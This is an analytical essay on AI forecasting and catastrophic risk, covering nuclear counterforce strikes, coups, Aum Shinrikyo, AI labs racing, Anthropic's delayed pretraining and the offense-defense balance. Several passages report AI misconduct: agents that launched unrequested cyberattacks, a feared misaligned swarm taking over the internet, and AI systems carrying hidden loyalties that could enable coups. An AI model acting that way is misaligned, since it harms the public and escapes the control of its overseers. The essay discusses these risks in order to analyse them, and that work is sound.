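Satellite cameras alone can't keep track of mobile missile launchers. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), cameras can see the ground only in daylight and fairly clear weather, or about 30% of the time over land. Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, but they used to be too expensive. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building 21 military radar satellites would cost at least $33 billion. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, and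 hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. An attacker would then need AI to find the launchers in all those images, and a launcher might still move before a weapon reached it.

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks most radar, the ocean is vast and noisy, and nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to notice patterns that people would miss. But the attacker would need a huge number of sensors, some of them in waters that its rival could defend, and the rival could confuse the sensors by playing recordings of submarines. Radar satellites might detect the waves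 made by a shallow, fast submarine, but Fetter and Sankaran say that a slow, deep one leaves no detectable waves.

### How many weapons would survive?

Suppose AI finds all 200 of a rival's weapons, and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

If an attack has a probability *p* of destroying each of *n* weapons, an average of *n*(1 − *p*) will survive, and the chance that none survive is *p*ⁿ.

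| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance of destroying all 200 | Chance of destroying all 10 in a small arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 35% |
| 95% | 10 | 1 in 28,500 | 60% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 99% |

The figures from Lieber and Press seem to make the bottom row achievable, at least for silos. If one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, three independent warheads have a 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% chance. Even then, the attacker would face an 18% chance of retaliation.

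Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. American military researchers have worked on using AI to find North Korean missiles before launch. Lieber and Press expect weaker nuclear powers to struggle to keep their forces secure.

A leader might accept a strike that leaves some enemy weapons intact. American policy has long included "damage limitation", the idea that destroying most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. Critics answer that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one surviving submarine could do far more harm than one surviving missile in a silo. Winter-Levy regards how much damage is acceptable as a political question, so a better forecast can't answer it.

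### Errors that spare many weapons at once

The assumption that failures are independent is wrong for an attack that relies on AI. If a new kind of camouflage hides one launcher from the system, it will probably hide every launcher that uses it. Firing three warheads at a target doesn't help if the target is a decoy.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that the system has located all 200 weapons correctly, in which case the attack destroys each one with 99.9% probability. There is a 5% chance that a hidden error spares half the arsenal. The average chance of destroying a weapon is then 97.4%. The table compares this attack with one that has the same average but independent errors.

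| | Independent errors | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average survivors | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Chance that none survive | 0.5% | 78% |
| Chance that 100 or more survive | Almost zero | 5% |

The possibility of a shared error makes this attack far more likely to succeed completely than the one with independent errors, but also far more likely to fail disastrously. A reckless leader might find a 78% chance of complete success tempting. A system can't allow for an error that nobody has noticed, so it would put that chance at 82%, and the leader might not know about the 5% risk.

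Fetter and Sankaran recount a US Air Force experiment in which an AI system overestimated its own accuracy. Researchers trained the system to recognize a missile using data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, though its estimate was 90%.

A rival could also cause such errors on purpose. In experiments, images altered to fool one recognition program have often fooled others built independently, so a second AI system may share the first one's blind spots. Many of these experiments used programs that are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but a military would need to confirm this before attacking.

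A state considering a disarming strike would have great difficulty finding out whether it would work. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the state would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row under realistic conditions. It could practice tracking a rival's launchers for years, but the rival might be saving its best decoys for a war, much as attackers in Axelrod's model save their tricks. It also couldn't safely test a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command network, because the rival might think a real attack had begun.

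Militaries usually fix such problems after a war starts. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused the American Patriot missile-defense system, which needed eleven software changes before it worked against them. A country attempting a disarming strike would have to get everything right the first time.

### Can deception keep up with AI?

AI can help a country hide weapons as well as find them. According to Lalwani, RAND researcher Edward Geist, who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset advances in surveillance.

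A country can disguise its missile launchers without AI. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary semi-truck. If a country had 300,000 ordinary semi-trucks and an attacker's AI system mistook only 1% of them for launchers, the attacker would have 3,000 false targets. A country could also use generative AI to produce fake radio signals that are hard to tell from real ones. Fetter and Sankaran think a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

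Geist has suggested that some problems in a disarming strike may be too hard for any computer, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. The case for deception doesn't depend on this claim, because even a very capable system can't detect a difference that its sensors didn't record.

### Could cheaper research make the strike possible?

An attacker might overcome these obstacles by building far more sensors and weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survived. Its rival could build more missiles, but each might cost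 more to build than to counter.

The article's numbers don't fully support this conclusion. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A tenfold saving would only make the two costs equal. In the example, the defense becomes much cheaper than the missile because the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, a hundredfold saving.

Even a tenfold saving may be optimistic. In the accounts of two rocket launch companies that Pimpale examines, research and overhead make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three, so parts and manufacturing would also have to become much cheaper for a tenfold saving. They might, since a satellite component that sells for more than $100,000 can contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware, but nobody has yet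 achieved the savings on which the whole forecast depends.

Rivals would also see thousands of new satellites and have time to respond. But Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analyzing data it already collects. A hidden advance like this could give the attacker a temporary advantage that its rival didn't know to counter.

### What if a country only believes its weapons are vulnerable?

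Such an advance would be hard to see, so a government can't be sure its rival hasn't made one. The government may start to act as if its own weapons were vulnerable even when they aren't.

An attacking leader can make the opposite mistake and think a strike would work when it wouldn't. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how people often overrate a new technology at first and stop looking for its errors. A leader who trusted an AI system's 82% estimate in this way might attack, especially if they already expected the rival to strike first or pull ahead later.

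Leaders have been cautious about such gambles in the past. During the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, US leaders held back partly because they didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept a claim that AI had located every Chinese weapon. But we can't infer from a few cautious presidents what a more reckless leader would do.

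A frightened rival can create danger without deciding to attack anyone. It might adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. It might also give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch, in case an attack kills the country's leaders. Winter-Levy warns that delegating authority, driving launchers faster and communicating with them less could help a force survive but also make accidents more likely.

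The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

False alarms are much more dangerous when a country is ready to launch quickly. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that an officer who trusted an AI warning system might not question it the way Petrov did.

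Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a decade, and launch on warning gives each alarm a 2% chance of causing a launch. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one accidental launch would be about 10%, even if no rival ever became able to disarm the country.

Better surveillance could also make sensible precautions dangerous. In a crisis, a country may move its mobile launchers out of their bases to protect them. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival that can see the preparations may think it has a last chance to attack before the launchers scatter.

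### Which danger is better supported?

There is stronger evidence that a frightened rival would react dangerously than that AI will make a disarming strike work against Russia or China. No country has ever attempted such a strike. The obstacles are severe except against small arsenals, since an attack on ten weapons doesn't need to be nearly as accurate.

Countries have changed their nuclear forces out of fear of an attack, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. More recently, the Pentagon has reported that China built at least 300 new missile silos and was moving toward launch on warning. Many analysts think China did this partly because it worried that its smaller arsenal might not survive an American attack, although its motives are disputed. Pimpale is much more convinced than Winter-Levy and Lalwani that a disarming strike could become possible, but all three expect fear of one to cause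 an arms race and riskier ways of handling nuclear weapons.

This evidence is indirect, because neither Perimeter nor China's silos show how a country would react to AI. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to judge AI's effect on nuclear stability. He expects most militaries to be careful, since they want weapons that work and stay under their control. But he thinks countries that doubt their weapons would survive an attack are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. If he is right, better AI tracking could push the most frightened countries into trusting AI to warn of attacks or even decide whether to launch.

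In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because countries haven't agreed on definitions or rules for it. A country could delegate launch authority to dozens of local commanders without breaking the agreement, since they would be human.

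## What changes when the reckless actor is a company or a small group?

A president who orders an attack needs analysts to estimate its chances of success, planners to prepare it and officers to carry it out. Any of them can object, stall or talk to a journalist. Companies and small groups have fewer such people, so their plans are often worse but also easier to keep secret. AI could improve those plans without anyone else having to know about them.

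### Advice that doesn't leak

Suppose 50 people have to know about a coup in advance, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI did most of the planning and only ten people had to know, the chance would be about 60%.

Plotters have always had to give up some secrecy to get good advice, because anyone who can spot a flaw in a plan can also report it. Plotters who ran an AI system on their own computers could have it look for flaws without that risk. A commercial chatbot would be less safe for them, since its provider can watch for misuse and train it to refuse.

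Such advice could help many coup plotters. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. A good forecast of which commanders would join, wait or resist would help plotters do this. Some plotters would also learn from the forecast that they were going to fail, and a few of them would presumably give up.

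Even a good plan needs people to carry it out. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take power. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how that obstacle could disappear. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers could also hide such loyalties in systems that armed forces later adopt. A handful of people in a government or an AI company could have sole access to superhuman abilities in strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. This last danger could come well before armies of loyal robots, because planning and hacking need only software. But until such robots exist, the plotters would have to persuade or trick somebody into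 using force for them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people, and it had money, trained scientists and several years to prepare. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, it turned to violence after failing in elections and set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. That year its members released what they thought was a deadly toxin near Japan's parliament and other targets, but the material was harmless and nobody noticed the attack. A 1993 anthrax attack killed some pets and birds but injured no people.

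The sect had more success with chemical weapons. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured.

Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led the most detailed study of these efforts, CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which researchers interviewed members on death row. Poor management seems to have caused much of the sect's trouble with biological weapons. Its paranoid leadership kept getting distracted, at one point by a laser weapon, and its scientists worked while underfed, short of sleep and regularly taking LSD. The sect also murdered a member who wanted to leave, which probably discouraged honest advice.

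AI could have supplied some of what was missing. A competent adviser would have told the group that its early attacks had done nothing and that it should stop changing projects, though the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, might not have listened. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* concludes that repeated failure didn't dissuade the cult. A forecast that the next attack would also fail might therefore have led the cult to improve the attack, whereas a government with limited aims might give up.

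Aum attacked the subway because it expected a police raid and hoped to disrupt it. The police raided the sect two days later anyway, and in 2018 Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers. A better forecast of the police response might have deterred the group, or led it to strike earlier and with more preparation.

Aum Shinrikyo is only one case, so it can't support broad conclusions. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult a key data point because there are so few cases to study. Aum's failures show that money and scientists aren't enough, but a calmer group with the same resources might have done much better without AI.

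### When one mistaken actor is enough

Aum meant to do harm, but people who mean well can also cause a disaster, and this becomes more likely as more of them gain the ability to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step that affects the rest, such as publishing dangerous research. If everyone relies on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because the most optimistic member can act even when all the others decide against it.

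Suppose ten actors are considering an act whose true value is −1, so nobody should do it. Each estimates the value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of estimating a positive value. The chance that at least one of the ten acts is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

If better forecasting halves the errors, each actor's chance of a positive estimate falls to 2.3%, and the chance that somebody acts falls to 21%. This is a strong argument for giving well-meaning people better foresight.

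A hostile actor who would truly gain 1 from the act, whatever the effect on everyone else, goes ahead 84% of the time with the larger errors. With the smaller errors, it goes ahead 98% of the time, because a mistake is less likely to put it off.

One such actor can cancel the benefit to the whole group. If nine of the ten mean well and one is hostile, the chance that somebody acts is 97% with the larger errors and 98% with the smaller ones. Adding more well-meaning actors can have a similar effect. With the smaller errors but 75 actors instead of ten, the chance is back to 82%. AI that makes forecasts twice as accurate could therefore leave the world no safer if it also lets many more groups act.

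All ten actors might also rely on the same AI model. In the extreme case they all get the same estimate, so either all of them want to act or none do.

| Chance that... | Larger errors | Smaller errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten acts, independent estimates | 82% | 21% |
| At least one of ten acts, same model | 16% | 2% |
| Most of the ten favor acting, independent estimates | 0.2% | Almost zero |
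| Most of the ten favor acting, same model | 16% | 2% |

When ten actors share a model, it is less likely that any of them will act recklessly, because there is one chance of a mistake instead of ten. But sharing a model also removes the protection of asking other people. Ten independent judges voting on the act would wrongly approve it about one time in 500. If they all consulted the same model, they would wrongly approve it about one time in six, and their unanimity would be falsely reassuring.

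Bostrom and his coauthors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people give weight to what others in the same position have decided. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is often whoever overestimated the item's value the most. Conforming works badly when the majority is wrong, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his coauthors concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle. For example, a conspirator who exposes a coup acts unilaterally, and most people are glad of it.

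### AI companies as forecasters

The companies that build AI are in much the same position as the ten actors. Each decides largely for itself when to train a more powerful model, before anyone knows how dangerous that model will be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to comparing this with rolling dice, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers' choices largely determine the size of the risk. That may be true, but developers still have to base those choices on forecasts.

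Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. On November 9, 2026, the company wrote that its newest model didn't meet this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

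Acting on a forecast makes sense here because a company that waited until the doubling was obvious would have less time to prepare for it. Anthropic may still have been late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

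Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The evaluators also say that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

### A six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first main stage of building it) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and its security against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

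Amodei's reasons included a forecast, which he gave in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

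Six weeks is a small part of that, and the effect may be even smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so it can make up most of the lost time.

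Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the AI Futures Project probably can't both be right. If Anthropic can make up nearly all of the six weeks, it has given up very little of its position. The time could still be valuable if the company uses it to make the next model safer or harder to steal.

Lifland is more enthusiastic about another of Anthropic's commitments, an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. The model predicts that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the 14-day wait would postpone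 superintelligence by 37 days. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement adds little support for either.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and was moving on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is reasonable today, but it depends on employees knowing what the company is doing, and they may know less as AI takes over more of their work.

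### When the lead is about to close

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic seems to be under the same pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to help improve future AI models.

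RogerDearnaley, a commenter on Amodei's announcement, uses rough numbers to explain why a cautious company might keep going. Suppose the company puts the chance that powerful AI turns out well at 80% if it builds the AI quickly itself, but only 60% if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping permanently would then make a good outcome less likely.

The choice is less clear if the delay is temporary. Suppose more safety work would raise the company's chance of a good outcome from 80% to 90%, but there is a probability *r* that the rival gets there first, which would lower the chance to 60%. Waiting then gives a 0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.6*r* = 0.9 − 0.3*r* chance of a good outcome, which beats 80% only if *r* is below one third.

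The company should therefore wait if it forecasts that its rival will stay far behind, and hurry if it forecasts that the rival is about to catch up. States that expect to lose their lead face a similar temptation to act early. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month to spend on safety. If so, a six-week delay would use up the whole lead.

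The rival may be making the same calculation. If each company thinks it is the safer one and sees the other close behind, both will hurry, although at most one can be right. A more honest estimate of their own safety might help, since a company that gave its rival the same 80% chance would lose nothing by waiting, but more accurate forecasts of each other's progress wouldn't, because the two really are close.

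## Does foresight favor attack or defense?

Better forecasts can push two cautious AI companies to hurry, but they can also help a country see an invasion coming. Political scientists use the term "offense-defense balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. A tool that moves this balance toward defense should make attacks less tempting.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If overcoming $1 million of defenses takes $3 million of attacking forces, the balance is 3 to 1.

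Suppose two rivals then get the same forecasting system. If the attacker now needs $4 million instead of $3 million, the system is defense-dominant. If the attacker needs only $2 million, the system favors attack, and if the figure stays at $3 million, the system is symmetric. This test assumes that both sides have the system. Even a defense-dominant system could help an attacker if the defender lacked it.

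A shift toward defense can make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks with few arms. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any wars are large. A tool that reduced attackers' advantage from large to moderate could therefore do harm.

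### What happens as both sides improve

The balance can also change when both sides grow stronger at the same rate. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a simple model of an invasion. Suppose a border has ten places to attack, each with room for one division per side, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly.

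If each side has one division, 0.8 of the attacker's division gets through. With two divisions each, 1.2 get through, because the attacker can mass at two thinly held places. But with five each, the defender has half a division everywhere and nothing gets through. Equal growth in both forces therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

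Foresight would be very valuable to this defender, which could stop two divisions with one if it knew which two places the attacker had chosen. The attacker would gain nothing from seeing the defender's positions, because an even line has no weak point. But real borders have weak points. France didn't extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through that gap in 1940.

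Garfinkel and Dafoe use a similar model for software flaws, and it also works for surprise attacks. Suppose there are 100 ways to surprise a country, and both sides use AI to search for them. The defender can block every one it finds. If the attacker finds a fraction *a* and the defender independently finds a fraction *d*, the attacker is left with 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable surprises on average.

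| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Usable surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 |

If both sides improve from finding 10 plans to finding 50, the attacker's options almost triple. They fall back to the original number only when both sides find 90, and even at 99 the attacker has about one left, which may be enough. The defender does better if both sides' systems tend to find the same plans, as they might if they used similar AI models.

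The eventual advantage to defense also depends on whether the defender can block the attacks it foresees. In missile defense, that advantage may never appear. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a missile and the defender fires one at each, then on average one missile in 10 gets through, or ten in 100. As both sides expand their arsenals in proportion, more missiles hit the target.

### Which forecasts help the defender?

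*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines the related question of whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps defenders more when attackers would have learned the information anyway or can't use it, and when defenders can find a cheap solution and spread it quickly. Research on software flaws often meets these conditions, because a company can write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Research on nuclear engineering doesn't meet them, because knowing how a uranium centrifuge is designed doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

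A published warning of attack helps the defender more than the attacker. The attacker already knows its own plan, so it learns little from the warning except that someone has noticed. The defender can use the warning to scatter its aircraft or call up reserves.

A forecast of where a country is weakest favors attackers if the country can't fix the weakness soon. Publishing it would be most useful to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to exploit the information but not to discover it themselves. They also warn that social weaknesses are harder to fix than software flaws. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognize each other.

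The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different distinction, between symmetric and asymmetric weapons, in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He calls violence "symmetric" because bad people can hit as hard as good people, and logical debate "asymmetric" because, at least under ideal conditions, it can only prove things that are true.

Good forecasts work against mistaken beliefs but not against bad aims, and an aggressor's beliefs may be true. A leader who correctly thinks that a neighbor is defenseless can benefit from an accurate forecast as much as one who correctly thinks that a war would fail.

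Even the advantage against errors may not grow steadily as reasoning improves. Alexander's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Slate Star Codex) suggests that on some questions more reasoning leads people further from the truth before it brings them closer, because the arguments that are easy to understand support the wrong conclusion. A mediocre AI adviser might talk a leader into a war that a better one would advise against.

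### Will AI favor defense for the next 5 to 15 years?

There is a more direct argument that AI prediction will favor defense for roughly the next 5 to 15 years. Defensive uses are fairly easy, since a warning system can be useful without predicting exactly what an attacker will do, and software can already plan unpredictable patrols. An attacker who wants a decisive advantage has to predict a rival's military actions in detail, which probably requires a lot of data that the rival tries to protect. If the attacker spots a temporary weakness, the defender can randomize its moves, as in the game with two targets.

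This is plausible, but the public evidence for it is probably biased. Governments advertise defensive systems to discourage attacks and hide offensive ones. The range of 5 to 15 years is also a judgment, not a calculation. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that such forecasts have often failed. Before the First World War, most analysts didn't realize that machine guns and barbed wire had moved the balance far toward defense.

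One of the argument's two recognized exceptions is weak states, which may not be able to adapt. A country with a single air base can't randomize where it keeps its aircraft, so AI could make it easier for a great power to attack. Strong countries can have this problem too. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told Pruet and colleagues that AI could help enemies find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations."

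The other exception is tracking nuclear forces, which could expose a small arsenal to attack or frighten a country into keeping its missiles ready to launch on shorter notice.

### Choosing the time, trying again and keeping the secret

Attackers also have advantages that better warning may not remove. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists nine claimed advantages for attackers in cyber conflict and nine for defenders, and considers how AI would affect each. He concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI favors, but his list is useful for examining the same question in war more generally.

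An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a defender stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. If AI lets the attacker try 1,000 times, the defender has to stop 99.9% of attempts to keep the risk the same. Lohn notes that failed attempts can reveal the attacker's methods, and that an attacker with a deadline may run out of time. Being able to keep trying helps hackers and terrorists more than armies, because a country can rarely repeat a failed invasion.

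Choosing the date can matter even more. Suppose a country would stop 90% of attacks on most days but only 50% on ten days a year, such as major holidays. An attack on a random day has an 11% chance of success. An attacker who can forecast those ten days can raise that chance to 50%. The defender can make the same forecast, probably more easily because it knows its own schedule, and put more people on duty. Lohn also thinks faster AI may help cyber defenders more than attackers, who already move quickly when they learn of a new flaw.

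Secrecy is harder for defenders to overcome, because an attacker can save its best deception for the attack itself. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might eventually reconstruct roughly what leaders said in a closed meeting without anyone spying on it. This ability would help a country facing an attack, but it would also help an attacker learn how that country planned to respond.

Pruet and colleagues add that the side whose AI plans further ahead could set traps. If a move looks good for five steps and turns out badly on the sixth, a system that looks only five steps ahead will recommend it. A small lead in planning could therefore suddenly become important.

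The case that foresight favors defense is still fairly good for large attacks on well-equipped countries, because these attacks are hard to hide and expensive to repeat. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, terrorism and attacks on weak states.

### How common do mistakes have to be?

The offense-defense balance doesn't cover catastrophes caused by mistakes, which forecasts might help prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that AI tools halve the number of these catastrophes but increase deliberate ones by 30%. If mistakes originally caused a share *m* of the risk, the new total risk is 0.5*m* + 1.3(1 − *m*) = 1.3 − 0.8*m* times the old one. The total falls only if mistakes originally caused more than 37.5% of the risk.

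More generally, if the tools reduce mistaken catastrophes by a fraction *c* and increase deliberate ones by a fraction *g*, the break-even share is *g* / (*c* + *g*).

| Reduction in mistaken catastrophes | Increase in deliberate ones | Share that mistakes must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 20% | 30% | 60% |

If Finnveden is right that unforced errors cause most of the risk of extinction, and their share is as high as 80%, the tools reduce the total in every row. The share could easily be lower for war, because some leaders expect to gain from it.

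Nobody knows any of the three quantities, and history is a poor guide to them. The worst catastrophes haven't happened, so there are no past cases to count. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there would have been about a 5% chance of that even if the risk had been 3.6% a year. A change in the risk would also be hard to notice. Halving an annual risk of 1% would raise the chance of getting through twenty years without a nuclear war from 82% to 90%.

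Wars are more common, but many are hard to classify. Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, for example, was deliberate but rested partly on a mistake. A tool's effect is also hard to measure. Early and Gartzke write in *Spying from Space* (2021) that researchers have struggled to show any systematic link between new technology and patterns of war and peace. One reason they give is that a new capability often changes the deals countries make, while researchers tend to look for changes in what countries do.

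### What moves the balance

The increase in deliberate catastrophes depends heavily on who gets the tools first. In the example with 100 possible surprises, the attacker starts with nine options. That number falls to five if the defender improves first and rises to 45 if the attacker does. Equal access prevents the worst case but doesn't guarantee safety, since two sides that each find 50 surprises are in more danger than two that each find 10.

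The effect of foresight also depends on whether an actor is dangerous because of its mistakes or its aims. Forecasts correct only mistakes, so the tools are safest where most of their users want to avoid harm.

Finally, the victim has to be able to respond. A week's notice may be enough to move aircraft or close a border, but it isn't enough to build an army. If a small state has no allies and nowhere to hide its forces, even a perfect forecast may not help it avoid defeat.

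### A short reprieve or a lasting one?

These conditions affect whether foresight could help end the time of perils. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.2% a year. The chance of surviving 500 years is then about 37%. If AI halves the risk for 15 years, but attackers then catch up and the risk returns to 0.2%, the chance is still about 37%. If the risk stays halved for all 500 years, the chance is 61%.

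A tool that helps attack and defense equally could still bring a short reprieve. Cautious governments might adopt it first, or it might prevent the most obvious mistakes before aggressive leaders learned to use it well. The reprieve would be valuable, especially if governments used it to remove some dangers permanently. But for a lasting fall in risk, prevention must keep its advantage as both sides improve.

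Under offensive-then-defensive scaling, defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because they may find and block nearly every kind of attack. The period before that could be dangerous, since attackers' options grow before they shrink. The pattern also assumes a fixed set of possible attacks. If new technology creates kinds of attack faster than defenders can block them, the safer stage may never arrive.

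## Could rivals share their warnings and forecasts?

A government that keeps its forecasts secret can use them to prepare for an attack, but not to calm a rival. If it shares some of what it knows, it may be able to correct the rival's mistakes before they become dangerous.

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to order a nuclear strike. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who could track the rocket but not identify it.

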